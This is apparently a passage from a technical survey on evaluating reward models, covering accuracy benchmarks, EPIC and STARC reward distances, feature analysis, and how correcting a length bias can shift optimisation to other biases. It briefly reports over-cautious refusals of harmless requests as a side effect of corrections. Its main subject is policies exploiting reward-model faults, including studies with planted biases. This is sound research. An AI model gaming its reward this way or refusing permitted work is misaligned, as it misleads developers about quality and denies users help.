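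They also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Its accuracy on safety questions fell by 5.8 points when the questions were altered, compared with 9.2 points for the ordinary model. But it had started from a lower accuracy, so it was right on only 73.1% of the altered questions, compared with 75.3% for the ordinary model. Choosing between models by the size of the drop alone can therefore favor the less accurate one.

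These benchmarks mostly assume one correct ranking. *RMGAP* (2026) instead tests 24 reward-model configurations on diverse preferences, which is closer to the problem of users whose tastes differ from those in the training data.

For robots, a new domain can mean a new scene, task, body or wording. *Robometer* (2026) tests its reward model on tasks and robot bodies that were absent from training. *D&A* (2026) uses newly collected recordings that no existing model could have trained on. They show 27 successes and 27 failures across 14 tasks, and each instruction has ten paraphrases. D&A's method, which separates describing a recording from assessing it, scored 0.67. Robometer scored 0.56 and RoboReward 0.43, although RoboReward's larger model had come first on its own benchmark. A plain prompt to the vision-language model behind D&A scored about 0.44, so specialised reward training didn't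 reliably beat general knowledge on these scenes. With only 54 recordings, small differences in score mean little.

According to *Beyond Pixels* (2026), reward models trained on large collections of robot demonstrations often overfit to appearance, so they score a scene wrongly when it looks different but means the same thing. Reward models can also give one trajectory contradictory scores when the instruction is paraphrased, and the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists a separate benchmark for this problem, RoboRM-Bench.

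### From accuracy to behaviour

A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts how well it picks the best of several responses better than it predicts how well it trains a policy with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses on seven standard tests, and the results correlated at 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. They also trained policies with 17 reward models and found that, above a fairly low score, higher-scoring reward models produced hardly any improvement in the policy. The policy's performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different prompts, even if the reward model was a top scorer.

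Other comparisons are also mixed. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench accuracy and policy performance, just short of statistical significance, and only 0.21 for the original RewardBench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between top models' RewardBench scores and the quality of the resulting policies. But *RoboReward* reported that gains in accuracy on recordings led to better reinforcement learning in simulation and on real robots. A developer can use accuracy to rule out bad reward models, but it's much less useful for picking the best of several good ones.

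A reward model's accuracy can be misleading. Suppose 99.5% of a policy's responses are ordinary, with true quality spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The other 0.5% are worthless, but contain a trick that makes the reward model score them 11. The chance that exactly one response in a random pair is worthless is 2 × 0.005 × 0.995, or about 1%. The reward model ranks those pairs wrong and nearly all the others right, so its accuracy is about 99%.

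Best-of-N selection picks a worthless response whenever the N candidates include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.995^N.

| Candidates | Chance of picking a worthless response | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5.0 |
| 16 | 7.7% | 8.7 |
| 64 | 27% | 7.1 |
| 256 | 72% | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.1 |

Selecting the highest-scoring responses improves quality at first, then destroys nearly all of it, while the average score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning can go further and produce a policy that writes only worthless responses. A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent this, because that policy's KL divergence from the original is log 200 ≈ 5.3, less than the 5.9 for best-of-1,000 selection. Someone who checked 1,000 test pairs would find about ten errors and might reasonably blame careless labelling.

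The general relationship depends on how well the test covers what policies can do. Let ε be the average absolute error of the reward model on the test distribution. If a policy produces no response more than K times as often as the test distribution does, the reward model's average error on that policy is at most Kε. The reward model can therefore underrate the best policy by at most K_best · ε and overrate the trained one by at most K_trained · ε. The trained policy can come out ahead only if

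regret ≤ (K_best + K_trained) · ε,

where regret is the true reward lost by using the trained policy instead of the best one. A low enough error does guarantee low regret when the test distribution covers everything a policy might produce. But no fixed error above zero is low enough for every test distribution, because a terrible response can be so rare in the test that its error barely registers. In the example, the worthless responses go from 0.5% of the test to all of the output, so K_trained is 200.

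Developers can avoid relying on this bound by testing the policy itself. In a simulator with a known true reward, they can measure regret. Elsewhere, they can have people or a gold reward model evaluate the outputs, ideally at several stages of training or several values of N. In the example, a test at only 16 candidates would miss the collapse at 256.

Testing the policy has drawbacks too. It takes a lot of compute, and a bad result may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward model. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a good result can also mislead. If a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks them A, C, B, the policy still goes to A. If a new environment blocks A, the policy goes to C, which the person likes least.

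### Distances between reward functions

Gleave and colleagues therefore compare reward functions directly, with a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). A plain numerical difference won't do, because rescaling a reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the numbers without changing the best policy. EPIC first removes any shaping by replacing R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

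where the average is over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Raising the potential of one state changes the first term and the average by opposite amounts, so the effect cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

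The coverage distribution limits how informative EPIC is, just as the test pairs limit how informative accuracy is. Suppose the packing robot's true reward has weights of (2, 0) for function and shape, and each packing decision is a separate one-step task, so there is no shaping to remove. If the coverage distribution has equal numbers of paintbrushes and mugs, learned rewards of (0, 2) and (1, 1) both have an EPIC distance of 0 from the true reward. Adding equal numbers of clay blocks and toothbrushes raises the distances to 0.71 and 0.38, respectively.

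The same condition appears in Gleave and colleagues' guarantee. They prove that using the best policy for reward R_B instead of the best one for R_A loses at most

16K · ‖R_A‖ · distance / (1 − γ)

in true return, where ‖R_A‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K again limits how much more often these policies make any transition than the coverage distribution does. The bound holds for any transition rules that meet this condition, which makes EPIC suitable for predicting behaviour in a changed environment.

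Researchers tested reward models in a maze task from Fu and colleagues, where a wall moves between training and testing. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward in the original maze, using data from random movement, an expert's movement or a mixture of the two. They then used each reward to train new policies in both mazes, with higher returns indicating a better reward.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, old maze | Return, new maze |
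|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to true reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Distance predicted returns well, including in the unfamiliar maze. The AIRL results give reason for caution about Fu and colleagues' success with state-only rewards. The policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards did well in the old maze, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards failed even there. The rewards were apparently reliable only for the movements the original policies made.

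Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make their own method fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, which scores higher than the goal. Neither random movement nor an expert often goes there, so the measured distance between the two rewards is tiny with data from either, but a policy trained on Mirage finds the spot. The fault showed up only with data from a mixture of the two, which goes round the wall and then wanders.

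EPIC deliberately ignores which transitions an environment allows. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, show that this prevents it from bounding regret as a share of the range of returns that policies can achieve. Their STARC distances (Standardised Reward Comparison) use the environment's rules. One version replaces the reward with

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V gives the value of each state under some fixed policy and the average is over the states S′ that the action can lead to. It then rescales both rewards to the same size and measures the distance d between them.

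The distance d between the learned and true rewards gives provable upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. If the learned reward ranks policy B at least as high as policy A, switching from A to B loses at most U · d of the range of true returns, and some such switch loses at least L · d. The constants U and L don't depend on the two rewards, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret in that environment. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the version above had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

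These distances are harder to estimate in realistic settings. In a simulated arm task with continuous movement, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct distance was zero. Their estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second target and 1.71 for the negated reward, so they ranked the rewards correctly despite the inaccurate values. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that EPIC can be computed exactly only in small environments. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC's averages include transitions unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and that the model's outputs are inaccurate on those transitions. All of these distances also require a true reward for comparison, which developers who need a learned reward usually don't have.

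### What the score depends on

An engineer can investigate what a reward model responds to even without a true reward to compare it with. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, tried three methods. Gradient saliency measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the score. Occlusion blurs one region of an image at a time and records the effect on the score. Counterfactual inputs are hand-made images that test a specific guess about the model.

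Researchers trained a reward model for a grid world in which an agent had to reach a goal block in one of two corners. The model received images from before and after each move. The correct rule was to compare the two images, because the agent covers the goal block when it arrives. Gradient saliency showed that the model relied almost entirely on the second image. The researchers guessed that it was giving a reward of 1 whenever no goal block was visible, and they confirmed this with hand-made images. The model gave a score near 1 when the goal was removed, and nearly 0 when the agent reached one of two goals.

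In the Atari game Seaquest, occlusion showed that the reward model relied mostly on the score display. When the researchers removed the display, the model's output became much noisier.

Neither fault in the learned rewards ruined the policy trained on them. In a grid world with two goals, a policy trained on the faulty reward did about as well as one trained on the true reward. In Seaquest without the display, the learned reward led to a game score of 540, or 58% of the 934 reached with the true reward. With the display, the scores were 712 and 1,746, or 41%. Saliency and occlusion treat every change in predicted reward as equally important, but multiplying all rewards by ten changes no decision, while swapping the two highest can completely change what the agent does. Michaud and colleagues note that the grid-world fault would matter if some object removed all the goals, because the agent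 would head straight for it.

For language models, researchers can vary one feature of a response, as Fein and colleagues did with length and hedging, or estimate the effects of many features at once. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, take the second approach. They divide features into targets, which developers want to reward, and spoilers, which the model may pick up by accident. They then fit

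score = α + Σ β · (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0) + error,

where α depends on the prompt. Each β estimates how many points a feature adds when the others stay the same.

GPT-4 Turbo labelled a dataset of 160,800 preference pairs for two target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 spoilers. The researchers compared an open reward model trained on this dataset with an earlier version that wasn't. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09. The coefficient for eloquence, a spoiler, fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so training reduced that bias but didn't remove it.

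The trained model still disagreed with the human label on 26% of the pairs. Some of those labels may be wrong. When GPT-4 Turbo had a preference on pairs that both versions got wrong, it agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time. The researchers also had a language model rewrite a sample of responses in a different tone while keeping their meaning. The trained model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%, and the odds of a new error were 13% higher when the preferred response became less positive.

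However, a regression has trouble separating confounded features. SEAL drops any feature that the others predict too well, so with the packing robot's original data it would have to drop either function or shape. Telling the two apart requires testing with new objects.

### A crossed test for shape bias

RM-Bench's crossing of style with substance suggests how to choose those objects. A tester could take modelling clay, which belongs in the art bag, and soap, which doesn't, and mould each into a stick and a block of the same volume and colour. None of the four should appear in the training data. A reward model with weights of 0.5 for function and 1.5 for shape would give these scores:

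| Material | Stick | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Clay | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Soap | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Only comparisons within a row isolate shape, and the stick scores 1.5 points higher than the block for both materials. Comparisons within a column isolate function, which changes the score by 0.5 points. The scale of a reward is arbitrary, so the useful figure is the ratio. Here, shape counts three times as much as function. If the stick scored higher than the block only when made of clay, the model would be combining the two features, and averaging the rows would hide this.

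Comparing the clay block with the soap stick shows whether the bias is strong enough to cause a wrong choice. But the two objects differ in both function and shape, so a wrong choice could also mean that the model gives function too little weight. Comparing the clay stick with the soap block doesn't help, because their function and shape go together, as they did in training.

The objects have to match more closely than in Amin and colleagues' look-alike tests. The tester should rotate colours across all four cells. Because a gripper may hold a stick differently from a block, the tester should either have the robot replay the same motion each time or edit the object into a fixed recording.

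The test needs several more materials, such as chalk and wax on one side and butter and cheese on the other. The sample size is the number of materials, not photographs, because a thousand photographs of the same clay would measure the shape effect precisely for clay but provide almost no information about chalk. If the effect varies between materials with a standard deviation of 1 point, testing 25 materials gives a standard error of 0.2 points for the average effect.

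People should judge the stick and the block too, because they may have a good reason to prefer one, such as a bag with a narrow pocket. The reward model is biased only if its preference goes beyond theirs. The tester should then let the robot choose from a table with many shapes, including rods longer than any in the crossed test, and record both the scores and the choice to tell a faulty reward from a faulty policy. This search may also find a shape that the crossed test missed, though testing a fixed set of objects can't prove that a bias is gone.

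A gold reward model could replace people for much of this work, but it can't reveal a bias that it shares with the model under test. Suppose the gold model has weights of (1, 1) and the learned model copies it exactly. Accuracy against the gold labels is 100% and the distance between the two models is zero, yet over the four objects in the earlier EPIC example both are 0.38 away from the true reward of (2, 0). Gleave and colleagues' distance obeys the triangle inequality:

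distance(learned, true) ≤ distance(learned, gold) + distance(gold, true).

The gold model can help measure the first term on the right, but the second requires human judgements. If testers can collect only a few human labels, they would do best to collect them for sticks and blocks of the same material, where a shape bias in the gold model would show.

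## Does removing one bias make another worse?

Removing one bias can make another worse, because training reinforces whatever still raises the score. Suppose a developer finds that a reward model favours long answers, measures the bias on a fixed set of responses, subtracts it, and checks the result on similar responses. When a policy is then trained on the corrected score, its responses change, and they may exploit any other faults in the reward model instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

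Correcting a reward model's bias towards long answers could worsen its bias against hedging. Reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, but phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" also make answers longer. As long as extra words raise the score, they partly offset the penalty for hedging. Once the developer penalises length, cutting the hedges raises the score both by shortening the answer and by making it sound more certain, even when the answer is a guess.

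### Possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy optimised for the original reward with one optimised for the corrected reward. They look at the change in true reward and any change in the average of a spurious feature other than the targeted one.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
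| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection may occur because the developer subtracted too much or because the feature carried real information about quality. Testing weaker corrections can help show which happened. If some partial correction beats no correction, the full one was too strong. If none does, the feature was probably useful.

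Which cell of the table applies can also depend on the audit set, the fixed examples used to estimate the correction. In one of their simulations, the reward included both length and length squared, so it rose with length among responses of average length and fell with length among very short ones. An audit set of average-length responses produced a correction that subtracted 1 point per unit of length, which led to harmful substitution. An audit set of short responses produced a correction that added 1.4 points per unit, which raised the true reward with a side effect. The reward model and starting policy were the same in both cases.

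### One audit result, five different policies

A small linear example shows why a fixed test can't distinguish these outcomes. Suppose people care only about accuracy, but the reward model's score is

length + confidence + accuracy,

with each feature measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. The correction removes length and leaves confidence + accuracy.

With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If the features are normally distributed under the starting policy, the average of feature k then moves by

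(1/β) × Σ (weight of feature j × correlation between j and k),

where the sum includes feature k itself, with a correlation of 1. Take β = 1 and a starting policy whose long answers hedge more, so that length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. Before the correction, confidence rises by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because the reward for length holds it down. After the correction, it rises by 1. The weight on confidence hasn't changed, but the policy is now twice as far above its original level of confidence.

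The table gives the movement in confidence and accuracy for five starting policies. Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated in all of them.

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with accuracy | Confidence, original → corrected | Accuracy, original → corrected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Success with a side effect |
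| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 → 1 | 1.25 → 1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | No effect |

Suppose the developer audits the correction on a fixed set of responses in which the three features are uncorrelated. The correlation between reward and length falls to zero, and pairwise accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. These results are the same for every row because neither the audit set nor the reward depends on the starting policy.

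Lamparth and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove an impossibility theorem. They hold the audit set, the original reward, the corrected reward, the true reward and β fixed, and vary only the starting policy. Depending on the starting policy, the result is success, success with a side effect, substitution or overcorrection. Everything an evaluator could measure on the audit set is identical in all four cases, so no score computed from it can distinguish them. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every audited response or adds more features to the analysis.

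In their version, length is positively correlated with the second spurious feature, so correcting for length reduces that feature. Their definition counts a change in either direction as substitution, although few people would object if a correction for length also made a policy less overconfident. If the correlation is negative instead, as in the table, the correction increases the second feature, and the proof still holds.

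The theorem shows that audits can mislead, not that they often do. It also assumes that the audit set differs from the starting policy's output. If the two match and β is known, an evaluator can reweight the audited responses by exp(score/β) to estimate what each optimised policy would do. This importance weighting becomes unreliable when the optimised policy concentrates on responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

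Ranking tests also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score changes no ranking, but the policy then trains as if β had doubled. Corrections usually change the spread of the scores, so part of any change in the policy may come from the change in spread alone. In the example above, the correction lowers the standard deviation of the audit-set scores from 1.73 to 1.41. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread before and after a correction, or rescaling the corrected scores to match the original spread.

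### What it takes to tell the outcomes apart

A second theorem shows that an evaluator can identify the outcome from both policies' outputs, the true reward of those outputs, and a list of the spurious features. The proof is short because averages of these quantities define the outcomes, so the theorem is mainly useful as a checklist.

The checklist requires developers to run best-of-N selection or short reinforcement learning with both rewards, then have a judge that doesn't share the reward model's faults evaluate the outputs. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two starting policies from different families.

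Real measurements are noisy, so the method counts a change as zero if it falls within the margin of error. A study with few runs has a wide margin, so it is more likely to find that nothing else changed. Testing more features makes false changes more likely. With 20 features and a 5% threshold, one would be expected to look changed by chance. The method also compares only averages, so it would miss a policy that became more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones by the same amount.

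### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution in reinforcement learning with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that scores several responses to the same prompt and shifts the policy towards the better ones. The reward was

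reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained four policies with different random seeds at each setting, for 600 steps each.

To measure confidence, they asked each policy 1,000 short-answer factual questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that each answer was correct. They also tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

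| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The strongest penalty shortened responses and did not reduce MMLU accuracy, but the policies gave more wrong answers on TriviaQA and stated slightly more confidence in them. Their stated confidence also predicted correctness less well. The chance that a random correct answer had higher stated confidence than a random wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems, so the penalty was responsible. There was no clear change in sycophancy, measured by how often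 the policy gave up a correct answer when challenged.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution. The harm is clear, but its size is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. The evidence that optimisation moved from length to confidence is weaker. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, but 0.15 of that came from the fall in accuracy rather than a rise in confidence. The penalty might have harmed free-form answers in some other way, such as by discouraging words that help the policy reach an answer. A test with single-letter answers wouldn't detect that kind of harm.

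A more direct test would check whether the reward model gives higher scores to the trained policy's more confident responses, after accounting for length. Lamparth and colleagues expect that it does, because other work has found that reward models favour confident answers, but they haven't run this test.

The penalty's strength was also fixed in advance rather than estimated from the reward model's length bias, which may have been small. Without a penalty, training lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, although a 256-token cap limited their growth. At λ = 8, training shortened them by 22 tokens. A correction matched to the actual bias might have done less damage. The classification also depends on using TriviaQA as the true reward. If MMLU were used instead, the same runs would count as neutral substitution.

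A 2025 experiment by Miao and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, suggests the same thing. The researchers applied the same kind of penalty to three larger policies. The policies' judged quality still fell late in training, and the remaining fault was over-cautious refusals. But the researchers gave only examples of them and didn't compare how often the refusals occurred with and without the penalty.

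### A calibration that passed its own test

Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined two published corrections for length, Fein and colleagues' projection and Huang and colleagues' calibration. Calibration, which subtracts the typical score for each length, had the clearer problem. Across five reward models, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses to all prompts were pooled. But best-of-N selection only compares responses to the same prompt, and among those responses the average strength rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

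These two correlations can differ because some prompts call for longer answers and also receive higher scores. Suppose one prompt has answers of 50 and 100 words, both scoring 1, and another has answers of 250 and 300 words, both scoring 3. The pooled correlation is strong, but length makes no difference within either prompt. A straight line fitted to all four answers rises by 0.94 points per 100 words. Subtracting it brings the pooled correlation to zero, but the longer answer to each prompt now scores 0.47 points below the shorter one. Selection only compares answers to the same prompt, so the calibration has biased it against longer answers.

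The table shows the results of calibration when each reward model chose the best of 64 responses. A win rate below 50% means that, after adjusting for length, the original reward model chose better responses.

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, open-ended | Win rate against original | Correlation within prompts, mathematics | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
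| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |

Calibration helped the DeBERTa model, which started with a strong length bias. In the four newer models, it left a bias against long answers on open-ended prompts and a bias towards them in mathematics. The projection left less length bias, reducing the average strength of the correlation between length and reward within prompts to about 0.035 on open-ended prompts and 0.007 in mathematics.

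The effect on the chosen responses was small, except that AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 3.6 points in mathematics. The size of the leftover correlation didn't predict the damage, since Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended up with the strongest bias against length but had the best win rate. Lamparth and colleagues used the calibration's default strength for every model, so tuning it might have helped.

These results show that a correction can pass one test and fail another, but they don't show a bias toward one feature replacing a bias toward another. The new bias still concerned length, and the researchers didn't measure any other spurious feature. A developer could have found this failure without training a policy, by measuring the correlation within prompts on the starting policy's responses.

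### What published corrections report

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to show that its correction succeeded without a side effect.

| Evidence | Number of works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| The policy improved, but the work did not track a stated list of other spurious features | 12 |
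| The effect of the correction on true reward is unclear or unmeasured | 13 |

For two of the five works in the first row, the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-evaluation. The second row includes *ODIN*, *RRM* and Crome. Crome's researchers did track response length and refusals, and the responses it selected refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than those selected by an ordinary reward model. None of the 30 works measured how confident the resulting policy was.

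Most of these works appeared before anyone had proposed this standard, and a lack of proof doesn't mean they failed. The length-penalty experiment doesn't fully meet the standard either, because it used only one starting policy. The survey found that reported successes don't rule out side effects. Such side effects can be large. *Patterning in Practice* reweighted preference data to make a reward model less dependent on style, and the model's accuracy on one group of easy safety comparisons fell by 44 points. The paper traced this drop to reduced weight on pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. It didn't train a policy, so this is evidence about the reward model alone.

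### When another feature takes over

Retraining a reward model without one biased feature can strengthen its other biases. Suppose every paintbrush in the packing robot's training data is yellow as well as long and thin, and no mug is yellow. Starting from zero, training gives function, shape and colour a weight of 0.67 each, for a total of 2. Deleting shape from the finished model leaves colour at 0.67. Retraining without shape raises function and colour to 1 each, because the two remaining features have to account for all the judges' choices. A yellow mug would then score 1 instead of 0.67.

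In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Zhiheng Li, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues similarly found that training an image classifier not to use one shortcut made it rely more on another that they hadn't labelled. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, also cites evidence that reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on others, and calls for research on how to measure these interactions.

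In Tien and colleagues' robotic feeding experiment, the reward model relied too heavily on other inputs when it had no information about the food. But that information was relevant to the true reward, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an engineer removes a spurious feature.

The closest parallel with a language reward model comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). The researchers first identified ways a policy had exploited a reward model. They then trained a new reward model on new preference pairs, in which a high-scoring response without these exploits was preferred to a response with at least one of them. When they trained a policy against the new reward model, quality on a separate test again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Most of this policy's exploits were different from the earlier ones.

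The new exploits are consistent with one bias replacing another, but the correction may not have caused them. Retraining alone may give a reward model different weaknesses, as Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison of random seeds suggests. Comparing the corrected model with one retrained without the corrective pairs would help separate the two explanations.

A policy doesn't always exploit an available bias. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers planted one bias at a time in the judge that scored a 4-billion-parameter policy. They tested four biases (towards particular words, formatting, tone and self-praise) on two datasets. The policy never learned to exploit tone on one dataset or formatting on the other. In the other settings, exploitation began at very different times, so a short test could miss it.

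Correlations between features don't reliably predict substitution either. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the prompt. Sycophancy did not clearly increase in the length-penalty experiment, even though this correlation suggests that penalising length could encourage it. The published dataset they used also contains each model's separate verdict on who was at fault, which was not reliably linked to response length.

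In other cases, fixing one bias might reduce another. Lamparth and colleagues cite Beigi and colleagues (2026), who found that training a policy to exploit either length or sycophancy also increased the other. If the two biases rise together, correcting one could also reduce the other.

Developers can also correct several biases at once, which leaves fewer known biases for the policy to exploit. *HARVE* finds that the cues policies exploit occupy several directions in a reward model's activations, and it removes the part of the scoring layer that lies along them. But a joint correction can behave differently on the policy's outputs than on the audit set, and testing on those outputs can rule out substitution only among the measured features. An independent audit of the Skywork reward model used in the length-penalty experiment found that it rewarded triple spaces between words and a made-up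 quotation from a named official, neither of which developers would measure if they tested only for length, confidence and sycophancy.
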